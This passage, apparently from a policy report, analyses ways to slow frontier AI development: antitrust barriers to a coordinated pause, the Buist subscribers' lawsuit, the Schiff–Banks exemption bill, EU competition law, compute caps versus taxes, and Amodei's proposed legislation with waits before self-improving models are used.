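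A badly designed domestic rule could also make matters worse. A cap on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own research, but it slows the leader most in the final stages, when models are most dangerous. The follower then narrows the gap while both countries have very powerful AI. In Gan's model, delay is much safer early on, when the follower's models are weaker.

Trump's objection that a slowdown would help China is thus right about a long slowdown but weaker against a short one. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might start with domestic regulation and seek an international agreement later. Inspections would then be working before anyone asked China to accept them. But regulating first would use up part of the American lead, leaving less time to respond if China secretly advanced during a later joint pause.

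### Whose interests a slowdown serves

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and calls the present race a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public, and asks whether the industry should regulate itself.

The race models strengthen this criticism. A limit that halves everyone's speed would lengthen the leader's head start, while a ceiling on capability would let its rivals catch up. Amodei asks for limits on the rate of progress and says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". A leading company would probably prefer this kind of rule whether or not it was worried about safety.

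Even a rule that treated developers equally could leave out losses to everyone else. The common rule in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* omits both customers' losses from waiting and outsiders' losses in a catastrophe. Developers left to themselves could therefore agree on a pace that is too slow for the public if customers' losses are greater, or too fast if outsiders' losses are greater.

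The best reply is that developers won't willingly support a slowdown unless it benefits them. A common limit removes a harm that they do to one another, so self-interest would lead them to support a good agreement as well as a bad one. Altman and Musk both supported the idea, though they had reason to oppose a rule that merely protected Anthropic's lead. But they did so before anyone had proposed detailed terms, so their support is weak evidence that the terms would be fair.

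Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators before its rivals had to is better evidence of sincerity, although admitting them is a much smaller sacrifice than falling behind. In his essay, Amodei also asks governments to make the evaluators compulsory and to help with coordination, and in November he followed it with a plan for legislation.

Karpf's question about who should decide is still a good one even if Amodei is entirely sincere. A public authority could consider the losses to customers and outsiders, and could choose a kind of limit that does not favour the leading company. Developers' reactions to a ceiling on capability would also help to show their motives. The leader would lose part of its head start, so if it agreed, it would be hard to argue that it was protecting its position.

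## Antitrust law and proposed exemptions

Developers who agree to slow down together risk breaking competition law, which is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less. A common rule removes the positional externality only if it binds every close competitor, but an agreement among all of them looks like a cartel to an antitrust lawyer.

### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts usually judge agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, asking whether an agreement's benefits to competition outweigh its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or per se, without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output.

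Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that a coordinated pause has the form of an output restriction, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products. A court that treated it as an output restriction would not consider whether the danger that prompted the pause was real.

Courts sometimes make exceptions, as in a 1984 college football case cited by Felstead (2025) in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. The Supreme Court used the rule of reason in that case because a league cannot exist unless its teams agree on rules. The same reasoning would protect a motor racing association that limits engine size. AI developers have a weaker claim to it because their customers are buying a model rather than a contest.

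Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers who defended a pact by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with them because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developers. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the cases differ mainly in scale.

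The two-developer example shows how a court might overlook an agreement's benefits to outsiders. Suppose each fast developer gives users benefits worth 15 and adds 50 to outsiders' expected losses. If both agree to be careful, users lose 30, outsiders' expected losses fall by 100 and the developers gain 20, for a net gain of 90. But a court that considered only competition would count the users' loss and ignore the outsiders' gain, and the developers' gain would look like cartel profits.

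The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses. A promise of leniency from those agencies would therefore not remove the risk of a lawsuit.

### Slowing down without an agreement

Section 1 applies only to agreements. A developer that decides by itself to slow down does not violate it, even if its rivals notice and slow down too. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company might have decided independently to stay out. Plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour.

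One reason a court might suspect a secret agreement is conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone. The difference between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt therefore matters legally. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by racing even if the others hold back, so a court might suspect an agreement if all of them slowed down at once. In a stag hunt, or in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the hazard is high enough, holding back can be each company's best response to what it sees the others doing, which would give the companies an innocent explanation for slowing down.

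Public promises are harder to classify. OpenAI's charter says that if a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Felstead thinks that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but that the rival would presumably have to consent to its help, which might create an agreement. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors carries less antitrust risk because Anthropic asks for nothing in return. But if several companies published such promises in reply to one another, a plaintiff could call them an offer and an acceptance.

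*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to organise a pause. When developers commit to pausing without a legal requirement, the antitrust risk rises with the strength of the commitment. A purely voluntary pause carries little risk, and a contract between developers carries the most. A shared auditor falls in between. Each developer would sign with the auditor rather than with its competitors, and objective tests would determine when to pause, but one company's failed test would still halt the others. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

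The commitments, notification, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove that the competitors had an agreement, a problem Felstead calls "the real quagmire." Developers therefore have a legal reason to prefer vague understandings, which are the hardest to verify.

### What the joint research law protects

Congress has already relaxed antitrust law for some cooperation between competitors. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and extended in 1993, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of a venture can also limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount.

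Felstead expects the act to protect developers who design tests together or exchange technical benchmarks. The act probably doesn't protect a pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a product. Developers might argue that this exclusion doesn't cover an agreement to slow only their research, but they would then have to explain why stopping research counts as a research venture.

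The protection also depends on a contract. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that arranging one is often too slow for AI, where a researcher who finds a flaw may need to call a counterpart at another company the same day.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in a federal court in northern California. The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege a single violation of section 1 and ask for triple damages and an injunction (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

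The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the proposal, the replies from Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the acceptance, and a September 15 statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, as the confirmation. Lehane said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

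The plaintiffs cite the companies' own statements about legal permission as evidence against them. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the first statement as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and the second as proof of intent. But a company may request a waiver because the law is unclear, so the request is better evidence of legal concern than of guilt. If courts accepted the plaintiffs' reading, companies would have a reason to avoid requesting waivers.

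The theory of harm is unusual because no price has risen. The plaintiffs say subscribers pay for continuing improvements as well as today's model, so slower improvement at the same price is a hidden overcharge. If a subscriber pays $20 a month for a model worth $25, and competition would have produced one worth $28, the overcharge is $3 a month and the triple damages are $9 a month.

To prove such a loss, the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement. They concede that products have not yet changed, because the alleged agreement dates from September and models take months to develop. The request for an injunction depends less on proving a loss, because it requires only a threat of harm.

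The existence of an agreement is also doubtful. The public statements set no limit on the speed of development and no starting date, and Altman's clearest commitment was to admit outside evaluators. Lehane's remark is stronger evidence, but companies can work together on safety without agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs must also distinguish any agreement from requests for regulation. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they do not object to companies asking for new rules or even for an antitrust exemption.

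The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. Karpf makes a similar complaint, that the industry should not set its own pace.

As of October 3, the companies had not responded and no court had ruled on the claims. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is set for December 23. The suit may fail, but it shows that a few public statements can expose developers to years of litigation.

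### What the Schiff–Banks bill would allow

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, had proposed an exemption on July 23, before the dispute began. The stated purpose of their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, is to clarify how antitrust law applies to sharing information about AI risks. But the bill would also allow companies to agree on "delaying or otherwise limiting" the development, training or release of AI, so it would cover a slowdown. An earlier draft from the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, covered only the exchange of information and assistance.

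The slowdown must address at least one of six risks:

- theft, copying or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that seriously threatens national security
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to one of these dangers
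- unauthorised access that could do so, or that benefits one of the four countries

Amodei's fear of an uncontrollable swarm of agents and the employees' concern about automated AI research both fit this list, but a slowdown to give workers or schools time to adapt would not.

The bill treats a slowdown differently from an exchange of information.

| | Exchanging information | Agreeing to slow down |
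|---|---|---|
| Advance notice to the Justice Department | Not required | Required, naming the specific risk and the limits |
| Government approval | Not required | Not required |
| Express ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts | Yes | No |
| Expiry date | None | None |

A company that relied on either exemption would have to show that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk. The bill allows other purposes only if they are insubstantial.

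Developers could find this test difficult to pass. A common limit appeals to them partly because it spares them an expensive contest. Amodei promised in his essay that companies could slow down without giving up commercial advantage, and the *Buist* plaintiffs quote that promise. A developer could answer that keeping its place is a side effect of the agreement, not its purpose. But few competitors would sign without that side effect, so a court might find it hard to separate from the purpose.

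The exemption for slowdowns doesn't explicitly ban price-fixing, but it covers only delays and limits on AI itself, so an agreement on subscription prices would still be illegal. Boycotts are a more serious concern. Developers might agree to restrict a powerful model to a few trusted customers, which would be a limit on its release but could also shut out smaller companies that depend on it. The developers would have to prove that security was the only substantial reason for the restriction.

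The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a slowdown if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the slowdown was likely to increase the covered risks overall. It could not do so merely because the slowdown harmed customers much more than it improved safety. The bill therefore addresses the objection from the engineers' case by not having courts weigh benefits, at least for companies that meet its conditions.

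The exemption for slowdowns would require companies to give notice before they start, so it would not protect an earlier agreement made without notice. It would not have covered the conduct alleged in *Buist* even if Congress had passed the bill in August.

### Would guidance be enough?

Supporters of an exemption say that antitrust law already prevents useful cooperation. Their best evidence concerns distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He said that, because of antitrust concerns, the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation and had not discussed how to counter it.

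Just Security gives another example that is closer to a slowdown. The government asks developers to let it examine new models for 30 days before release. A developer might be willing to allow 90 days, but not if its competitors would launch two months earlier. The developers could solve this problem by agreeing to all wait 90 days, but that agreement might be illegal.

The same people wrote that analysis and the Law Reform Institute's draft bill, so they are advocates for the bill as well as experts on it. They also concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries limit cooperation. Antitrust law has not prevented all cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and, by Lehane's account, were working together in 2026 without any exemption.

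Other experts think guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would be enough. The agencies published general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024. They could issue new ones that cover AI safety. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, a procedure called a business review.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) prefer guidance to an exemption. One says industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another notes that agencies can correct guidance more easily than Congress can correct a law. The Chamber quotes only seven contributors, all anonymously, so the paper is a poor measure of expert opinion, though it is a useful collection of arguments.

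Guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers in *Buist*, or state attorneys general. It may also be unsuited to a slowdown. Under the 2000 guidelines, the agencies generally would not challenge a collaboration whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, or a research venture with at least three independent rivals. Those limits protected customers by keeping enough competitors outside the collaboration, but a slowdown works only if every close competitor joins.

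A third group thinks existing antitrust law is sufficient. One of the Chamber's contributors suggests that a standard-setting organisation could handle safety concerns without an exemption. This seems right for shared tests and incident reports, which Felstead also expects to survive a legal challenge, but it is much less convincing for a limit on the speed of development. Another contributor opposes an exemption, arguing that the government should regulate AI directly, which would make an agreement between developers unnecessary.

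The disagreement is therefore smaller than it appears. Guidance could probably let companies share most safety information, but a binding agreement to slow down needs stronger protection.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes a compromise in which Congress would amend the joint research law to allow limits on output that respond to a specific danger, provided they are temporary, transparent and open to review. Courts would then judge such limits under the rule of reason instead of condemning them outright. Courts might still not count safety as a benefit unless Congress also told them to consider it.

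Supporters of an exemption often cite the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had said in 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent companies from warning one another about cyberattacks, but companies remained nervous until Congress passed an exemption. That history supports a law protecting the exchange of information, but it is a weak precedent for letting AI developers agree to slow down, because sharing warnings about attacks doesn't require companies to sell less of anything.

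### A shield for the leading companies

Some critics think AI companies want an antitrust exemption for their own benefit. After the companies asked Congress and regulators for one broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration accused them of "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption to such powerful companies.

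A slowdown alone would do little to protect the leading companies from competitors, because those that did not slow down would catch up. The charge that a slowdown would protect the leaders is more plausible if they could also hold back outsiders, for example by jointly denying them access to models, or if they chose a limit that preserved their own ranking. A company could sincerely support such a limit and still profit from it.

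A pact could also benefit the companies at their customers' expense, even if it harmed no one else. Competition forces the companies to spend heavily on the next model, and a pact would let them spend less while charging the same price. This is the harm alleged in *Buist*. Customers would bear it even if the safety benefits were larger, so critics want someone other than the companies to decide whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

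### Permission without enforcement

An exemption would let developers coordinate, but it would not require them to or punish them for cheating. In the two-developer example, an agreement to be careful is worth 10 to each. Suppose signing it brings a one-in-five chance of a lawsuit that costs each developer 60 (triple a loss of 20). The expected cost is 12, which is more than the agreement is worth, so neither signs. If an exemption cut the chance to one in twenty, the expected cost would fall to 3, and both would gain by signing.

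Repealing antitrust law would remove one deterrent to making an agreement, but it would not deter developers from breaking one. Secretly speeding up would be as profitable as before, so the chance of catching a cheat in time would still have to be at least 69%.

An exemption could help indirectly by letting developers openly hire a shared evaluator and show one another evidence of compliance. They might also be able to write a contract with penalties and enforce it in court, which they could not do if the contract were illegal. Talking and inspecting one another might be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma developers would need the penalties too.

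An exemption also can't make a developer cooperate if it prefers to race. SpaceXAI, for instance, does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, although Musk supported Amodei's call. If even one competitor stays out, the others may refuse to take part.

### Safeguards against abuse

The Schiff–Banks bill relies mainly on lawsuits and injunctions after a slowdown has begun. A stricter law could require the government to approve the terms first and supervise the agreement while it lasts. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers can judge how an agreement affects customers, but not whether a training run is dangerous, so they would need help from a technical agency. Because prior approval would take time, the law could let companies pause immediately in an emergency and require approval for pauses longer than a few weeks.

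Expiry dates would stop a temporary agreement from becoming permanent. They would also force developers to show that the danger still existed, as Felstead's proposal for temporary and reviewable pauses implies. But a fixed date can weaken the agreement early, because developers who know when it will end might start preparing to race well before then. A review that could renew the agreement would leave its end uncertain and preserve more of the incentive to comply.

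A ban on sharing prices is easy to justify, since developers don't need them to check how fast others are building AI. The bill's express ban on sharing prices could apply during slowdowns as well. Release dates and research plans are harder cases because they are commercially sensitive but also reveal whether a company is keeping its promise. An independent evaluator could collect them and tell the other developers only whether each company was within the limit. Developers would then have less information to collude with, although they would have to trust the evaluator.

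The public should also be able to see the terms of a slowdown agreement. Under the bill, the government would have to keep a slowdown notice secret, so customers might never learn that their suppliers had agreed to slow down. There is a good reason to hide the details of a dangerous capability, but not to hide that an agreement exists or what limit it sets.

### The position in Europe

An American exemption would not protect developers from European law. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty names agreements that limit or control "technical development", which describes a slowdown more directly than the Sherman Act does. The treaty allows exceptions for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, if customers receive a fair share of the benefit and substantial competition remains. A pact that included every leading developer would have difficulty meeting the last condition.

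The EU is more favourable to joint research. But the 2023 regulation that exempts it, which Felstead quotes, is based on the assumption that customers will benefit from better products and "a quicker launch". Developers could use that argument to defend shared safety testing, but they could hardly use it to defend delaying a launch.

The EU's AI Act offers a different route to common standards by requiring every provider of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Developers can follow such rules without agreeing to anything with one another, so competition law does not prevent them from doing so.

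## Compute caps, taxes and legal limits on speed

A government can slow AI development by law, so that developers do not have to trust one another or risk an antitrust suit. The law could cap compute, tax it, or control when developers may train and use new models. Compute is a common target because it depends on chips, buildings and electricity, which are harder to hide than ideas.

### What a cap would count

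The narrowest cap limits the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform in a single training run. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁶ in 100 days. An inspector who knows the type and number of chips and how long they ran can therefore check a developer's figure.

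The table shows how long this data centre would take to reach three thresholds. The lowest comes from a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence.

| Operations | Source | What applies above the threshold | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty (2025) | A ban on training | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Extra safety duties | 3 days |
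| 10²⁶ | California's 2025 law on frontier AI | Transparency duties | 29 days |

Only the draft treaty would set a cap. The two laws allow training runs of any size, and the threshold determines which developers have extra duties.

A cap on single training runs misses much of the research, because developers also run many smaller experiments and use finished models to write code and test ideas. A cap on total research compute would cover all of this, but inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, and that monitoring chips could verify rules on large training runs. But a model doing research for its owner may look much like one answering customers' questions. Safety research is also hard to separate from capability research,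 because real safety work can advance capability too.

Installed chips are the easiest thing to count. Gan, citing *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), notes that compute is detectable and quantifiable. But a cap on chips also limits compute for customers and safety research, and developers can choose which use to cut. At full speed in Gan's scenario, customers get 45% of a developer's compute. A developer willing to stop serving customers could therefore lose 45% of its chips without cutting its research.

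The AI Futures Project would instead require companies to use minimum shares of their compute for outside customers and for safety research, and let them use the rest for capability research. With minimums of 60% for customers and 20% for safety, at most 20% would be left for capability research. A customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause. But minimum shares do not limit total compute, so developers could keep racing by buying chips faster. If a developer's compute doubles every six months, a 20% share is four times as much compute after a year.

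Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that data centres report how their compute is used. Regulators could find breaches by checking those reports against chip sales, electricity bills and what evaluators see inside the company. A company training a model in secret would have to use chips that it had not declared or had declared for another use.

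### When an equal cap preserves the order

In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute. If two evenly matched developers with 100 units each must cut their research compute to 25, both work at half speed and neither gains a lead. A cap has to be strict to have much effect, since halving research compute slows progress by only 29%.

Developers that start with unequal compute will disagree about the cap. One with 100 units of compute works twice as fast as one with 25. A cap of 25 units each would remove the larger developer's advantage, while a rule that cut both to a quarter of their current compute would preserve it. The larger developer therefore has reason to prefer a percentage cut and the smaller one a fixed cap, even if both want to slow down.

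Better algorithms weaken any fixed cap on compute. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, then after two years a run of 10²⁵ operations achieves what used to take 8 × 10²⁵. A regulator could lower the cap on a schedule, but the schedule would be hard to set because developers keep many of their discoveries secret and don't all improve at the same rate.

A cap also makes these discoveries more valuable, because a developer that cannot use more compute can still get ahead by using its existing compute more efficiently. Competition would shift towards hiring researchers and buying data. The cap would still partly work, since higher salaries cost developers money but add danger only if they speed up research.

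A cap on data centres in one country also gives companies a reason to rent chips and train models in another. A rule that applied to a company wherever it trains would be stronger, but it would still not bind foreign developers. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with strict controls on chip exports to China, a block on China's remote use of data centres, and better protection of models and algorithms. These measures would make a domestic limit last longer, but they do not slow the research that Chinese companies can do with the chips they already have.

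Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that even a cap that everyone obeys could increase the danger in a market with few firms if developers respond by diverting resources from safety.

### One cap per developer or one for the industry

A cap on each developer does not limit the industry's total. If three developers may each use 25 units of compute for research, a fourth developer raises the total from 75 to 100. An industry-wide cap of 75 would limit the total regardless of the number of developers, but someone would have to divide it among them.

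An auction would allocate speed permits badly. In the two-developer example, suppose the government sells one permit to be fast. The winner expects a payoff of 72 and the other developer expects 18, so each would bid up to 54, even though using the permit lowers their combined payoff by 10. A power plant usually pays a high price for a pollution permit because cleaning up would be expensive, but an AI developer might do so mainly to keep the permit from a rival.

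Equal shares that developers cannot sell would avoid this problem. But each new developer would shrink everyone else's share, so existing developers would have a reason to keep newcomers out.

Whether a cap on each company or on the whole industry matters more depends on where the danger comes from. If the danger depends on the least cautious developer, as in Polborn's model, an industry cap would do little to stop one company from using most of the allowance recklessly. If every developer adds its own chance of disaster, as in Gan's model, the industry total matters too. A law could set both caps.

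### Setting a price or a quantity

The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes with caps in a 1974 article, *Prices vs. Quantities*. A regulator who knew everything could get the same result with either. But when the regulator does not know how much firms gain from an activity, a tax fixes the cost of the activity but leaves its amount uncertain, while a cap fixes the amount but may forbid something valuable.

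Suppose developers gain Gx − x²/2 from working at speed x. They know whether G is 8 or 12, but the regulator knows only that both are equally likely. With a tax of 4 per unit of speed, developers speed up until the gain from another unit, G − x, falls to 4. They therefore choose a speed of 4 if G is 8 and a speed of 8 if G is 12. With a cap of 6 instead of the tax, they choose 6 in both cases. The table shows the average gain minus the harm, leaving out the tax because the government receives what developers pay.

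| How harm grows with speed | Tax of 4 | Cap of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit of speed does 4 of harm | 20 | 18 |
| No harm up to a speed of 4, then (x − 4)² | 36 | 38 |

When harm grows steadily, the tax is better because it lets developers go faster when speed is worth more. When harm grows ever more steeply, overshooting is costly and the cap is better. The tax's advantage is

σ²(c − b) / (2c²)

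where σ² is the variance of G (4 in the example), c is how quickly the gain from another unit of speed falls as speed rises (1), and b is how quickly the harm from another unit rises (0 in the first row and 2 in the second). The formula gives 2 and −2, as in the table.

The irreversibility of a catastrophe strengthens the case for a cap over a tax. A regulator who sets a smoke tax too low can raise it the following year, but one who sets a tax on racing too low may not get another chance. Irreversibility alone does not settle the choice, because harm would still grow steadily, as in the first row, if every unit of speed added the same chance of catastrophe. In Gan's racing model, most of the danger arises late in development, so the case for a cap is strongest then.

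The contest effect adds another reason to prefer a cap. In Weitzman's argument, a firm's gain that is hidden from the regulator is also a gain to society, but much of what a developer gains from racing is a loss to its rivals. Suppose speed x has a social value of 8x − x²/2 before harm, each unit does 4 of harm, and the contest adds either 0 or 4 per unit to developers' private gain. The best speed is always 4, and a cap at that speed yields a net benefit of 8. The best single tax is 6 per unit, which leads to a speed of 2 or 6 and a net benefit of only 6 in either case. The cap now does better even though harm per unit is constant, because a strong contest makes developers go faster under a tax without making their speed more valuable to society.

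Gan cites earlier work finding that taxes also fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A developer that underestimates the danger to itself will go too fast even if the tax covers all the harm to others, while a cap limits it whatever it believes.

These arguments favour a cap when regulators are mainly uncertain about how strongly developers are competing. A tax becomes more attractive when regulators are more uncertain about how much patients, customers and scientists would gain from faster AI, because it lets development speed up if those gains are large.

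### What expensive compute does to safety

A compute tax might also change how developers split their compute between performance and safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and make this choice. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. A disaster hurts all the developers, and in the main version of the model any of them can cause one.

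If a developer spends X_p on performance and X_s on safety, its performance p and safety s are

p = B·X_pᵝ and s = A·X_sᵅ / pᶿ

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, A and B are constants, and α and β measure how well compute improves safety and performance, respectively. The parameter θ measures how much harder stronger systems are to make safe. Multiplying spending on both safety and performance by c multiplies s by c^(α − θβ). Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes identical developers safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

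Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. If expensive compute leads it to halve both kinds of spending, that chance rises to 85% when θ is 2, but falls to 77% when θ is 0.5. A compute tax therefore helps if danger grows faster than safety as spending on both rises. There is little evidence on whether this is true of frontier AI, because researchers know much less about how compute improves safety than about how it improves performance. The model also doesn't include time, so it leaves out the main benefit of slowing down in Gan's model, which is more time to learn.

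Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidizing compute for one developer. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the other developers can barely compete and the favoured one can focus on safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk, since the developer may use it to improve performance without getting far enough ahead to shift its focus to safety. Subsidizing a developer that is much more cautious than its rivals usually improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more cautious often reduces it.

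A government that wants to support a responsible company may have to give it a subsidy large enough to end the competition. The government also can't make sure that the company uses the subsidized compute for safety, since the same chips can be used for capabilities work. Cloud companies already give some developers discounts on compute, and Jensen and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example.

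### Choosing what to tax

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share its costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for oversight. Several American proposals serve the last two purposes but would do little to slow a race. For instance, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public fund. Because companies would pay it only once, it would give them little reason to slow down afterwards.

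A tax on electricity would make each extra hour of computing cost more. Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Ohio's tariff, by contrast, requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less. This protects households from paying for unused power, but it also means a developer would save little by idling its chips.

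An electricity tax would be easy to collect because utilities already measure electricity use. But meters cannot separate the electricity used for AI, let alone for capability research, from other use. Taxing all of it would also make safety research and customer service more expensive. Exempting companies below a threshold would protect small ones, but the law would have to count the compute of related companies together. Otherwise, a large developer could avoid the tax by splitting its research among subsidiaries.

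*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* warns that companies may move their computing to countries with lower taxes. The government would then lose the revenue and find it harder to inspect the chips. A tax on the developer's worldwide compute would reduce this incentive but would need reliable records from other countries.

The rate matters as much as the tax base, because a tax on hazard alone can be too low to outweigh the contest effect.

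Taxes have a practical advantage in the United States because Congress can pass them by simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need a larger majority in the Senate. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. But the president can veto a tax bill too, and a public affairs professor told Newsweek to expect the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes.

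### Who gives up compute for safety research

If a law requires more compute for safety research, that compute must come from customers or from capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares the two sources by how much service customers lose. Taking compute from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that researchers will free up when the takeoff period ends.

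The better source of compute therefore depends on how much compute customers will get after takeoff. In Gan's baseline, customers should give up compute if their share will then be above 63.5%, and capability research should also contribute if it will be lower. But if research takes more than about 64% of compute before completion, capability research is the better source even if customers can use all the compute it later frees. Anthropic devotes 73% of its compute spending to things other than paying customers, which suggests by that test that research should contribute, though not all of that spending is on capability research.

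Gan also finds that developers should do the extra safety research early, because what they learn makes every later stage safer. If customers give up about two months' worth of services, at the takeoff period's average level, early safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. In both cases, the best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the risk by less than one percentage point more.

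These results assume a fixed pace of capability research. Gan models a single regulated developer and uses a deadline to represent its rivals. Since competing developers would respond to a safety requirement by racing faster, a minimum for safety research works best alongside a maximum for capability research.

### Amodei's plan for legislation

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would control development directly. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Stanton describes what the law would include:

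- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, with disclosure of serious incidents
- mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, with government power to block releases, training and internal use
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company, as Amodei proposed in September
- a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement
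- a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

The speed limit could be a wait before a much more capable model may help build its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days.

A 90-day wait would usually delay progress by less than 90 days, because the developer can go on using its previous model. If the new model makes research k times as fast as the old one did, a wait of w days costs

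w × (1 − 1/k)

days of progress. With k = 1.5, a 90-day wait costs 30 days. With k = 10, it costs 81. The wait therefore slows development most when a new model would speed up research most, which is when losing control of the process is most likely.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would set it back less than five days at k = 1.5. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He considers a case in which six more generations of models are enough to reach a dangerous level. The waits would then total at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

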